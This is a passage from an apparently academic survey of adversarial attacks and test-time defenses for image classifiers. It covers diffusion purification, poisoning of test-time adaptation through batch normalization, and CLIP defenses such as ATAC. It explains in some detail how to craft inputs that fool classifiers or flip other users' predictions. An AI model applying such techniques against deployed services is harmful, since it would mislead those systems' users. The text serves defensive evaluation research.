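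To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through 100 runs of a large network, which ordinarily takes more memory than is practical. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients and randomness as further obstacles.

To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores only the final image, then solves a second equation that reconstructs the denoising path backward and accumulates the gradient. The gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but with steps of ordinary size, the reconstructed path can drift from the original path. They checked the method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, where the error shrank with the step size, but this is little evidence of its accuracy with a real denoising network.

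The 70.64% was measured on 512 test images using AutoAttack with these gradients, averaged over 20 random draws. The best adversarially trained model of the same design scored 65.24% on the same images. Nie and colleagues also ran some of the checks that Croce and colleagues recommended. Accuracy was 89.58% under attacks transferred from the static model and 85.42% under Square Attack. They took these results as evidence that DiffPure does not mask gradients. But random variation in the model's scores can make Square Attack less effective, as it may have done with SPSA in the tests of ADP.

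When Nie and colleagues denoised without adding fresh noise, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defense more robust, but it could also have weakened the attack, in which case the higher figure overstates the defense's robustness.

### Three questions about the attack

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that against diffusion purifiers, the adjoint method was not the best source of gradients, AutoAttack was no longer better than plain PGD, and BPDA was no longer the strongest attack.

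They replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps as in many small ones. The attacker can therefore run a short version of the defense that fits in memory, compute its gradient directly, and test the resulting image on the full version. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. The surrogate gradients made the attack much stronger even though they belong to a slightly different process.

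The stable neural ODE had already lost its reported gain in the 2022 re-test. Its original evaluation had also used the adjoint method to compute gradients. With direct gradients, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 49.28%, more than four points below that of its static model.

DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 17 points more than under PGD. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest that the defense's randomness may interfere with AutoAttack's automatic choice of step size, a problem PGD avoids by using fixed steps.

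To answer the third question, Lee and Kim compared BPDA with their best attack that used gradients of the defense. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that steers the denoising toward the original image, and DISCO purifies images without a diffusion model.

| Defense | BPDA | Best attack using the defense's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
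| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

The result for ADP nearly matches the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found with a different attack, which makes a mistake in either test less likely. Lee and Kim recommended PGD with averaged gradients, computed through the whole defense if memory allows and otherwise through a surrogate process.

### The full gradient

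Li and colleagues computed the gradient through all 100 denoising steps. They used checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the others during the gradient calculation. This saves memory but takes longer. With 200 attack steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw, attacking one image took 400,000 runs of the denoising network.

DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.64% and doubling the number of attack steps gave 46.16%, both within the random error of about 1.3 points. A longer attack of the same kind would therefore probably not do much better, though a different kind might. (Li and colleagues give 51.13% as the earlier result from Lee and Kim's method. That figure is probably for a larger classifier than the one behind the 46.84%.)

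They then tested denoising without fresh noise. Accuracy was 41.21%, less than five points below the version with fresh noise, compared with a gap of 31 points in the original tests. The two groups used slightly different deterministic methods, but most of the apparent benefit of randomness seems to have come from the poor attack in the original tests.

The number of denoising steps hardly affected the deterministic version's accuracy. Cutting the steps from 100 to one changed robust accuracy from 41.21% to 41.41% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.50% to 91.80%. The other 99 steps had made the defense slower to run and increased the computation needed to attack it, but had not made it more robust. The random version needs more than one step, since its clean accuracy with a single step was only 17.58%.

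With five deterministic steps, raising the noise from the usual level to that of *t\** = 0.15 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Nie and colleagues had found the best robust accuracy at *t\** = 0.075, possibly because their attack was too weak to show the benefit of more noise.

### Why the identity stand-in fails

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) links the use of BPDA on purifiers to the assumption that purifiers bring attacked images close to clean ones. An attacker needs to know how the purifier responds to different changes in the image, and those responses may differ greatly even when the assumption is true.

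The one-dimensional example that Nie and colleagues used to check their gradients shows how. Suppose natural images vary along some direction with variance *s*² and follow a normal distribution. The share of a small change in that direction that survives purification is then, on average,

$$\frac{\alpha s^2}{1-\alpha+\alpha s^2}$$

With α = 0.9, about 90% of the change survives if *s*² is 1, but only 8% if *s*² is 0.01. Natural images vary much more in their broad patterns of light and dark than in fine, pixel-level patterns, so a diffusion purifier should erase most fine changes and let many broad ones through. Under the identity stand-in, both kinds would survive in full, so the attacker uses much of the budget on changes that the purifier removes.

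In their 2024 paper *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues presented an attack of the same name and tested how much it matters to include the purifier's own response in the gradient. When they took the gradient only at the purified image and left the rest of the attack unchanged, accuracy rose by 27 points for DiffPure and 30 for GDMP.

### Randomness and repeated attempts

Averaging gradients over random draws works best if one perturbation can fool the classifier under most of the possible purifications. Wang and colleagues argued that diffusion purifiers often don't meet this condition. Suppose half the possible purifications fail when a certain pixel gets brighter and the other half fail when it gets darker. The average gradient for that pixel is then close to zero, and the attack makes no progress on it. An attack aimed at only one half could fool the classifier about half the time.

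DiffHammer estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. Within 150 attack steps, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for ordinary PGD, and it came close to its best result after about 20 steps. But Li and colleagues' PGD attack, which used more steps and more draws, reduced accuracy to 42.2% on a classifier of the same design. DiffHammer's advantage may therefore be mostly speed.

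Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of repeated attempts. DiffPure purifies the same image differently each time, so an attacker who fails once can submit it again. If an image fools the classifier in 20% of purifications, at least one of ten submissions will succeed 89% of the time. In their test, 46.3% of attacked images fooled the classifier in some purifications but not in others. When they counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right in all ten purifications, accuracy on attacked images fell to 22.66%. The attack doesn't explain all of this loss, because only 76.56% of unaltered images passed the same test.

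Which figure matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker with one attempt faces the average, while one who can keep trying to log in needs only one success. A login page can block a user after ten failures, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that this protection doesn't exist in settings such as spam and phishing, where the system keeps no record of earlier attempts.

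Kassis and colleagues also found errors in the software behind earlier attacks. Because of rounding, some programs ran the denoising network at slightly different diffusion times when they recomputed a step. Others averaged over too few random draws. None included the gradient through the guidance, the part of purifiers such as GDMP that steers the output toward the input image. They reported that even DiffHammer's gradients were faulty. After correcting these problems and using up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10, they reported that accuracy over repeated purifications fell below 17.19%.

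They argue that the defense fails because an attack through the whole defense targets the denoising network more than the classifier. Like any network, the denoiser can make mistakes, and an attacker can steer it toward images that the classifier gets wrong. Nie and colleagues had tried attacking the diffusion model alone, by making its output differ from its input as much as possible. Accuracy under this attack was 85.04%, compared with 75.91% when they attacked the whole system with a comparable method. Apparently the attacker needs the classifier's gradient to know which changes to the output will cause an error.

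A defender can reduce the risk from repeated attempts by purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that this helped, since an attack then has to fool most of the purifications. But they still brought accuracy down to about 0% against the vote, using broad, smooth changes that link neighboring pixels. This fits the calculation above, in which broad changes mostly survive purification. They contrast this attack with those that stay within a fixed norm, so its result is not directly comparable with the figures at 8/255.

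### Newer purifiers

Most successors to DiffPure are designed to keep more of the original image or remove more of the attack. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes two that use guidance. GDMP adds noise gradually and uses guidance to restore the image, while MimicDiffusion is designed to follow the path the diffusion model would have taken from the clean image. The paper also notes that such guided methods lack basic evaluations.

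Estimates of GDMP's robustness differ. Li and colleagues found 22.07%, close to Lee and Kim's 24.06%, but DiffHammer reported 41.64%. Different settings or the software errors could explain the gap. If all three groups tested equivalent versions, the lower figures are the better estimates.

*Purify++* (2023) combines a better diffusion model with faster denoising and tighter control of randomness, and reported state-of-the-art results. In Li and colleagues' re-test, it scored 43.75%, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. The re-test used 512 images and had an error of about two points, so the difference is not a clear improvement.

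Li and colleagues' own purifier, ADBM, has better support. DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained only on clean images with noise added, and it relies on attacked images looking much like clean ones once noise is added to both. To avoid this assumption, Li and colleagues fine-tune the diffusion model on attacked images, so that it learns to remove the attacker's change together with the noise. They keep the classifier fixed and use it to find harmful changes for training.

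Under the same attack, ADBM scored 47.7% on CIFAR-10, against 42.2% for DiffPure. It also outperformed DiffPure by 8.2 points on SVHN and 3.0 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. ADBM's developers ran these comparisons and counted one purification per image, so the results do not measure the risk from repeated attempts.

Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier that repeats the purification several times, gradually changing the amount of noise. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure and never designed an attack specifically for it.

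### Purification by compression

Räber and colleagues studied a related defense that compresses and decompresses an image before classifying it. Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's change. Some learned compression models replace the lost detail with plausible texture, such as drawing similar leaves in place of the exact ones on a tree. The researchers call this property realism. A diffusion purifier similarly fills in plausible detail after adding noise.

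They attacked several compression models with PGD, BPDA and methods designed for compression. Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable level of realism, so they could vary realism within a single network. The table gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier under the best attack found for each.

| Compression | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
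|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 26.68 | 39.00 | 12.20 | 21.10 |
| CRDR | 16.30 | 34.50 | 8.60 | 21.18 |
| JPEG | 5.19 | – | 0.24 | – |

At 4/255, the two realistic settings score about the same as the best adversarially trained model of similar size in Nie and colleagues' tests, which had 37.89%. But that model faced the full AutoAttack suite, while Räber and colleagues normally ran PGD for only ten steps and tested MRIC only with PGD. Li and colleagues used 200 steps on diffusion purifiers, so a longer attack on the compression models might well lower their scores.

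Räber and colleagues checked for masked gradients and concluded that they do not explain the results. The compression models are also deterministic, so the attacker doesn't have to average over random draws. Realism could still help partly by weakening the attack, since a model that invents detail may be harder to optimize against. Räber and colleagues themselves describe realism as an obstacle that future attacks need to overcome.

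### Comparison with adversarial training

Li and colleagues compared purification with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same classifier design for both. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first attack column limits the change to each pixel value to the usual 8/255. The next two limit the sum of all the changes (ℓ1, at most 12) and their overall length (ℓ2, at most 1). In these three columns, they used the full-gradient PGD attack against the purifiers and AutoAttack against the other models.

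| Defense | Clean images | 8/255 per pixel | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit | Square Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.44 |
| Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 | 76.30 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 90.53 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 91.50 |

DiffPure still raises a classifier's accuracy on attacked images from zero to about 42%, but at the usual budget, adversarial training scores 28 points higher. The adversarially trained model in the table learned partly from about 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. A diffusion model therefore added more robustness by generating training data than by purifying inputs, and it did so without slowing down predictions.

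Purification does better against the other two kinds of attack, which the adversarially trained model was not trained against. This matters because a defender may not know which kind of attack to expect. The comparison would be fairer if it included models trained against several kinds of attack at once.

The Square Attack results are less persuasive. Li and colleagues present them as a realistic case in which the attacker doesn't know about the purifier and sees only the outputs. But full-gradient PGD lowers DiffPure's accuracy to 42.2% at the same budget, so changes that fool the model exist for most of the images that survive Square Attack. The protection lasts only until attackers have a good copy of the defense or a better way to search for those changes despite its random outputs.

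The original DiffPure took 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 190 times as long as the classifier alone. Using fewer denoising steps eliminates most of this delay. On different hardware, Li and colleagues measured 4.42 seconds with 100 steps, 0.248 with five and 0.060 with one. With a single step, ADBM still scored 45.7% at 8/255. Fine-tuning ADBM takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model. A majority vote would multiply the computation per prediction by the number of copies.

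Developers who can't retrain a classifier may still find purification useful. Li and colleagues trained an ADBM model with one classifier and then put it in front of another, a vision transformer, where it scored 28.9%, compared with 25.0% for DiffPure. The protection evidently depends a good deal on the classifier behind the purifier.

Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Wang and colleagues tested this with two such classifiers and three purifiers: DiffPure, GDMP and one that optimizes the image to be more probable. Under the best attack on each combination, the first classifier scored 60.0% without purification and 51.8% to 58.3% with it. The second scored 53.1% without purification and 49.3% to 53.1% with it. The scores with purification are averages over ten purifications, so they do not include the extra risk from repeated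 attempts. As in the 2022 re-test, none of the purifiers improved a classifier that was already robust.

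## Attacks that exploit adaptation itself, 2023–2026

In the tests described so far, attackers altered the images they wanted the model to misclassify. If a model learns from the inputs it receives, an attacker can also submit images that make it misclassify someone else's unaltered image. This attack, known as data poisoning, normally requires access to a model's training data, but a model that adapts at test time learns from inputs that anyone with access to it can submit. DENT+ had already lost accuracy when an attacker chose which images shared a batch.

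### How one image changes another's label

Most of these attacks work through batch normalization, which rescales each internal value *z*:

$$z' = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A static model uses a mean μ and a standard deviation σ stored from training, so *z′* depends only on the image. Tent, DENT and many other adaptation methods recompute both from the current batch.

In an invented example, one of a network's internal values is 1 for six images in a batch of 20, 2 for eight images and 3 for the other six. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.775, so a value of 3 is normalized to (3 − 2)/0.775 = 1.29. The network labels an image "cat" when the result is above 0.5 and "dog" otherwise, so it correctly labels a cat image whose value is 3.

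An attacker replaces two of the images that had a value of 2 with images that have a value of 12. The mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to 3.10. The cat picture still has a value of 3, but its result is now (3 − 3)/3.10 = 0, and the network answers "dog". With the stored mean and standard deviation, the result would have stayed at 1.29.

An attacker can optimize pixels to change a model's internal values across dozens of layers at once, but can't set those values directly. Malicious images in one batch can also harm predictions in later batches, because many adaptation methods update weights and keep the changes.

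### An attacker who sees the whole batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced the Distribution Invading Attack. In its targeted version, the attacker chooses another user's image *x* and a wrong label *y′*, then searches for a set of malicious images *M* that solves

$$\min_{M}\; L\big(f(x;\,\theta(M \cup B)),\; y'\big)$$

Here *B* is the rest of the batch, including *x*, and θ(*M* ∪ *B*) is the model after adapting to the whole batch. Most adaptation methods take only one small gradient step per batch, so Wu and colleagues ignored the weight update and tracked just the change in the normalization statistics. The attacker therefore didn't need to know which adaptation method the victim used. For networks without batch normalization, the attack has to exploit the weight update.

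This attacker knows the model's current weights and can read every image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In the main tests, the malicious images could contain anything. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a model using Tent, with batches of 200, gave the chosen image the chosen wrong label.

| Corrupted test set | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
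| CIFAR-10-C | 23.20 | 45.73 | 83.87 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26.40 | 72.80 | 100.00 |
| ImageNet-C | 98.67 | 100.00 | – |

On ImageNet-C, an attack with ten malicious images succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each of the six adaptation methods tested. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255, the attack needed 32 malicious images to succeed nearly every time.

A second version is designed to cause as many errors as possible on other users' images. With 10% malicious images, it raised Tent's error on the unaltered part of ImageNet-C from 45.45% to 75.01%. A targeted attack can also be made hard to notice by designing it to preserve the labels of the other images. On CIFAR-10-C, such an attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the remaining images fell by only about two points.

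### An attacker who sees only its own images

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected that assuming an attacker can read other users' images and the model's current weights exaggerates the danger, because customers of a cloud service normally can't. They also considered it unrealistic for an attacker to inject all the malicious images before adaptation begins, as the earlier TePA attack does.

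The attacker knows only the original model and submits batches between those of other users. It keeps a local copy of the model and adjusts the copy to match the answers that come back. It uses the copy to craft images whose internal features resemble those of ordinary images, so that the damage carries over to other users' inputs. One version aims for very uncertain predictions that favor no particular wrong class, which cause large weight updates. Another aims for confident wrong predictions spread across the classes.

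The table gives the percentage error on other users' images in CIFAR-10-C when half of all inputs are malicious and arrive at regular intervals. The last column shows the most damaging of the seven attacks tested on each method.

| Method | No attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 43.81 | 43.81 |
| Tent | 19.72 | 73.86 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 45.20 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 18.34 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 19.12 |

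Poisoning made Tent much worse than not adapting, but it barely affected CoTTA and ROID. Both average the adapted weights with earlier or original ones, so no single batch can change the model much. Even under attack, their error was less than half that of the static model. This is a good argument for continuing to adapt in a service whose main problem is blurred or noisy images.

Su and colleagues also added protections to plain entropy minimization one at a time. Together, skipping uncertain images, requiring consistent predictions on altered copies and averaging the weights reduced the error from 54.07% to 20.22% under the confident attack and from 73.86% to 19.76% under the uncertain one.

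However, neither attack was designed to defeat weight averaging, so these figures may be too favorable to the defender. But the attacker was also unrealistically strong. It supplied half the traffic and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual budget of 8/255.

### Wrong answers only for marked images

An attack that pushes many images toward one label is easy to notice because that label suddenly becomes common. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) designed an attack that affects only images with a particular mark, such as a patch in each corner or a faint wave pattern. The attacker might put the mark on an object that another user's camera later records. The marked image gets the attacker's label only if it is in the same batch as the attacker's images.

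The attacker prepares those images on a local copy of the original model, without knowing the adaptation method or seeing anyone else's inputs. At each of 500 steps, the attacker randomly divides the images into three groups, puts the mark on the first, adds the current perturbations to the second and leaves the third unaltered. The attacker then adjusts the perturbations so that the marked images get the chosen label while predictions on the unaltered ones change as little as possible.

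These two goals conflicted in 99.9% of steps. An attack that simply added them together succeeded 37.65% of the time on CIFAR-10-C with the wave pattern. Giving priority to the wrong label raised the success rate to 91.03%. Without the attack, marked images got the chosen label only about 3% of the time.

The attacker again supplied half of each batch, with changes of up to 16/255. The success rate was about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when most shares were near 10%.

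The overall frequencies of the labels stayed close to normal, but individual labels could still have been wrong, since errors in different directions can cancel out. The stealth goal did not make the attack harder to detect on another measure, which compares predictions on an image and an altered copy. That measure shifted by 20.19 with the stealth goal and 20.12 without it, so a service that used it might still detect the attack.

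### Robust normalization and ensembling

The most direct countermeasure is to use statistics that a few extreme values can't move far. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the batch mean with the median. They proved that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the ordinary values if fewer than half the values are malicious. This guarantee is limited, because a shift within that range can still change the predicted label.

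MedBN also still computes the variance as an average, in this case of squared distances from the median. In the 20-image example, the median stays at 2 after the attack, but the standard deviation is 3.26. The cat picture gets (3 − 2)/3.26 = 0.31, and the network still classifies it as a dog. Replacing the standard deviation with the median distance from the median would raise this value to 1, and the network would classify the picture as a cat. When Park and colleagues tried this replacement, it defended well but substantially reduced accuracy, so they kept the average.

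They reported that MedBN outperformed earlier defenses across three test sets, seven adaptation methods and four kinds of attack. It did less well against the attack on marked images, lowering the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C with the wave pattern only from 90–96% to 77–84%. Part of the reason may be that the attacker supplied half the batch, which is just outside the theorem's limit.

Another explanation, from Nguyen and Nguyen, is that attacks are hard to optimize through MedBN because a median has a zero gradient with respect to every value except the middle one. Their attacker avoids this problem by preparing the images on a model with ordinary normalization. Some of MedBN's apparent strength under direct attacks may therefore come from obfuscated gradients.

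Weight averaging worked better at first. With the wave pattern, the same attack succeeded only 13.60% of the time against CoTTA. Blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images raised this to 41.44%, even though the attack still wasn't optimized against the averaging. Filtering out images with uncertain predictions is also unreliable, because an attacker can make malicious images that produce confident predictions. In Park and colleagues' tests, malicious images made up 20% of the images before filtering and at least 15% of those that remained.

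SAFER, the wrapper for methods such as Tent, makes four randomly altered copies of each image, all blurred or smoothed. Of the original and the four copies, it drops the one whose internal features match the others least. Tent then updates using a weighted average of the remaining predictions. This takes roughly five times as much computation. It also creates another link between inputs, because the weights depend on feature statistics for the whole batch.

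The table shows accuracy on PACS, a set of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, averaged over the four styles. The attacks are transfer attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Model | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 80.1 | 58.6 | 37.6 |
| Tent | 85.4 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8 | 52.9 | 25.0 |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
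| Tent with SAFER | 84.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

Tent did better than the static model when there was no attack and worse when at least half of the images were altered. MedBN didn't help, but the test wasn't fair to it because the scores include the altered images, whose labels MedBN isn't designed to correct, and the attacker controlled at least half the inputs. Compressing every image as a JPEG gave nearly as much protection as SAFER with much less computation.

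*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* leaves white-box attacks through the adaptation loop to a separate study. That study might also find low accuracy, since the paper's own EOT attack lowered accuracy on the paintings to about 6–7%, compared with more than 70% under the transfer attack.

### Keeping inputs separate

A static model classifies each image independently, but with batch adaptation, one image can affect the prediction for another. Standard measurements of robust accuracy don't capture this effect because they count errors only on images the attacker has altered. The Distribution Invading Attack leaves the victim's image unchanged, so limiting changes to that image offers no protection. These studies attacked methods built for natural corruption, but DENT recomputes the same statistics and should have the same weakness. A developer who adds such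 a defense to a robust classifier may therefore gain no robustness and expose other users to a new kind of attack.

The risk disappears if the model processes each image alone and then discards the update, as standard test-time training does. Purifiers that alter one image at a time, such as SOAP and DiffPure, also avoid it. Resetting the model only between batches, as DENT does, prevents lasting damage but doesn't protect images in the same batch as an altered one. None of these designs makes a model harder to fool on images the attacker alters.

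Adapting to each image separately avoids this risk but usually performs worse than adapting to a batch, as Wu and colleagues noted when they excluded single-image methods from their tests. One image gives a poor estimate of the statistics that produced most of Tent's improvement, and a model that resets after each image can't use what it learned from earlier ones. Separate adaptation also takes more computation because the images in a batch can no longer share one update.

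Wu and colleagues also tried mixing stored statistics with those of the batch. When they gave the stored statistics 60% of the weight and used an adversarially trained classifier, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C fell to about 20% when 10% of the images were malicious, with little loss of accuracy. They warned that an attacker with more images could still succeed. A service could instead adapt separately to each customer's images, so that a poisoned batch would harm only the customer who sent it. Customers with few images would then benefit little from adaptation.

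## Test-time defenses for CLIP and their re-tests, 2025–2026

Since 2025, researchers have built new test-time defenses for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. Some of these defenses reportedly raise accuracy under attack from almost zero to 60% or even 80%, but nearly all such figures come from tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defense. When researchers tested some of the defenses against attackers who did know about them, most of the gain disappeared.

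### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. OpenAI trained the two networks on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that an image and its text would get similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class with the closest text:

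$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i\; \cos\big(f(x),\, t_i\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the image's embedding, *t_i* is the embedding of the text for class *i*, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Users can change the classes just by writing new texts, which is called zero-shot classification.

An image's similarity scores for different classes are often close together. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog". CLIP usually divides these values by 0.01 before turning them into probabilities, so it gives "cat" a probability of 98%. If an attacker swaps the two values, CLIP gives "dog" that probability instead.

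CLIP has almost no robustness to adversarial examples. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tested it on 16 datasets, where its accuracy averaged 61.51% on clean images. A ten-step PGD attack reduced this average to 2.70% at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and to 0.09% at 4/255.

Adversarial training on CLIP's full training data would require attacking hundreds of millions of images, so developers usually fine-tune the pretrained image encoder on attacked images from a smaller dataset. The most robust of the fine-tuned models that Xing and colleagues tested scored 28.76% at 1/255, but its clean accuracy was only 42.30%, 19 points below the original CLIP's. At 4/255, the best score was 10.70%. More thorough training might do better, since these models were trained on one small dataset with a two-step attack. Still, losing so much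 clean accuracy is a serious drawback in a model valued for working on almost any set of classes. A test-time defense leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and, ideally, has little effect on clean images.

### Counterattacks and prompt tuning

Xing and colleagues noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, while stronger noise moves it disproportionately far. They called the first effect "false stability" and concluded that the attack had trapped the image in a misleading region. Their defense, test-time counterattacks (TTC), tries to push it out:

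1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves.
2. If it moves by at least 20% of its length, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still in place.
3. Otherwise, use a few gradient steps to find a change within 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from its starting point.
4. Add a weighted average of the changes found along the way, giving later steps more weight, and classify the result.

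The search in step 3 leads away from the current embedding but doesn't favor the correct label. Even so, TTC raised average accuracy to 39.17% at 1/255 and 20.63% at 4/255. Versions of the anti-adversary layer and the hedge defense adapted to CLIP reached only 12.01% and 13.81% at 1/255, and about 1% or less at 4/255.

Xing and colleagues used two gradient steps against the smaller attacks and five against the larger ones, although a real defender wouldn't know the attacker's budget. Five steps also reduced accuracy on clean images more, from 59.69% to 34.00% on ImageNet. They recommend at most three steps when the budget is unknown.

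*R-TPT* (2025) describes robust test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the model's text prompts for each image using a modified form of entropy minimization. The method then combines the predictions for many altered copies of the image, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings are close to those of other copies. The theory is that a copy still affected by the attack will be an outlier. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, object that wrongly classified copies can also form a tight cluster.

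Su and Balogh timed the defenses on 1,000 images. CLIP alone took 3.6 seconds. TTC took 20.7 seconds, about six times as long, and R-TPT, with 64 copies per image, took 916 seconds, about 250 times as long. Their own defense, ATAC, took 18.4 seconds.

### An attacker who doesn't know about the defense

Xing and colleagues assumed that the attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does to an image before classifying it. They therefore generated adversarial images against CLIP alone, then applied TTC to those images. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which describes a defense that adjusts its noise to each image, makes the same assumption and reports an average gain of 52.41 points at 1/255. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) also makes this assumption and lists six earlier defenses, including TTC and R-TPT, with results obtained under it.

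The assumption is sometimes reasonable. As *R-TPT* points out, developers tend to choose from a small set of public models, so an image that fools one may fool many systems. Someone who posts such an image hoping to get it past any filter built on CLIP can't tailor it to each one. A fast defense that stops the image is useful even if a more determined attacker could get around it.

The assumption is much weaker when an attacker targets a particular system. Developers often publish their defenses with code and recommended settings, so the attacker can try the likely ones. An attacker who can submit images and see the labels can also use a label-only attack such as RayS, which requires no knowledge of the defense. If one defense became popular among CLIP's users, attackers would soon account for it.

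An attacker who doesn't know about the defense can still choose between untargeted and targeted attacks. Most tests of these defenses use untargeted PGD, which pushes the image away from its true label and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, and ATAC's results differ greatly between the two.

### ATAC and attacks that raise accuracy

ATAC, short for augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction, changes the image's embedding directly. Flipping or rotating an image often weakens an attack, so the embedding of a flipped or rotated copy should lie closer to where it belongs. ATAC makes five copies *x_i*, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It then computes

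$$d_i = f(x_i) - f(x), \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i, \qquad f^* = f(x) + 7\,\bar{d}$$

and classifies the corrected embedding *f\**. (The paper prints the difference *d_i* with the opposite sign, but its explanation requires this one.) ATAC applies the correction only if the copies move the embedding in similar directions, with an average cosine above 0.85 between each *d_i* and their mean. Clean images usually produce more scattered movements, so ATAC leaves most of them alone.

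Su and Balogh reported that ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy over 13 datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255. In the same tests, R-TPT scored 33.05% and TTC 19.74%. But ATAC scored only 60.20% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it classified 91.80% of attacked images correctly and 79.39% of clean ones. The gap was largest on Country211, where the model has to name the country a photograph was taken in. CLIP classified 15.25% of the clean photographs correctly without ATAC, and 65.55% of the attacked ones with it.

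A competent attack can't make a model more accurate, because the attacker can always submit the original image. In another test, Su and Balogh let the attacker change every pixel value by up to half the full range, and ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.36% to 88.74%. With that budget, the attacker could turn every image into the same gray square. ATAC uses no randomness, so it would give every square the same label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally sized classes, so ATAC's accuracy there would be at most 10%, but under PGD it was 98.25%.

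#### How the attack reveals the label

According to Su and Balogh, the effect arises because untargeted PGD uses the true label to compute every step, so its perturbation moves the embedding away from that label in particular. A defense that can estimate the direction of this movement can push the embedding back toward the correct label.

A simplified calculation shows how far this can go. Let *s* be the true class's lead over its strongest rival in the clean image, which is negative if CLIP already gets the image wrong. Suppose the attack lowers the lead by *a*, the altered copies undo a fraction ρ of that, and the defense moves the embedding α times as far as the copies did. The lead after correction is

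$$s - a + \alpha\rho a \;=\; s + (\alpha\rho - 1)\,a$$

If αρ is greater than 1, the correction more than cancels the attack. ATAC uses α = 7, so this happens whenever the copies undo more than a seventh of the attack.

Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean picture of a cat for a dog, with *s* = −1. An attacker lowers the lead by 8, to −9, and the copies undo a quarter of this. ATAC then raises the lead by 7 × 2 = 14, to 5, and the model correctly answers "cat". If the attacker had lowered the lead by 16, the final lead would have been 11. The stronger attack makes the correct answer more secure, though the model would have answered "dog" without any attack.

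Su and Balogh tested this explanation with attacks that use the true label less or not at all. The table shows accuracy in percent, both averaged over six datasets and on CIFAR-100 alone.

| Attack | CLIP alone, average | With ATAC, average | With ATAC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, 4/255 | 0.03 | 81.36 | 86.27 |
| Untargeted PGD, half the full range | 0.00 | 88.74 | 95.05 |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 0.03 | 54.13 | 44.52 |
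| Moving the embedding as far as possible, without a label | 10.04 | 37.51 | 21.52 |
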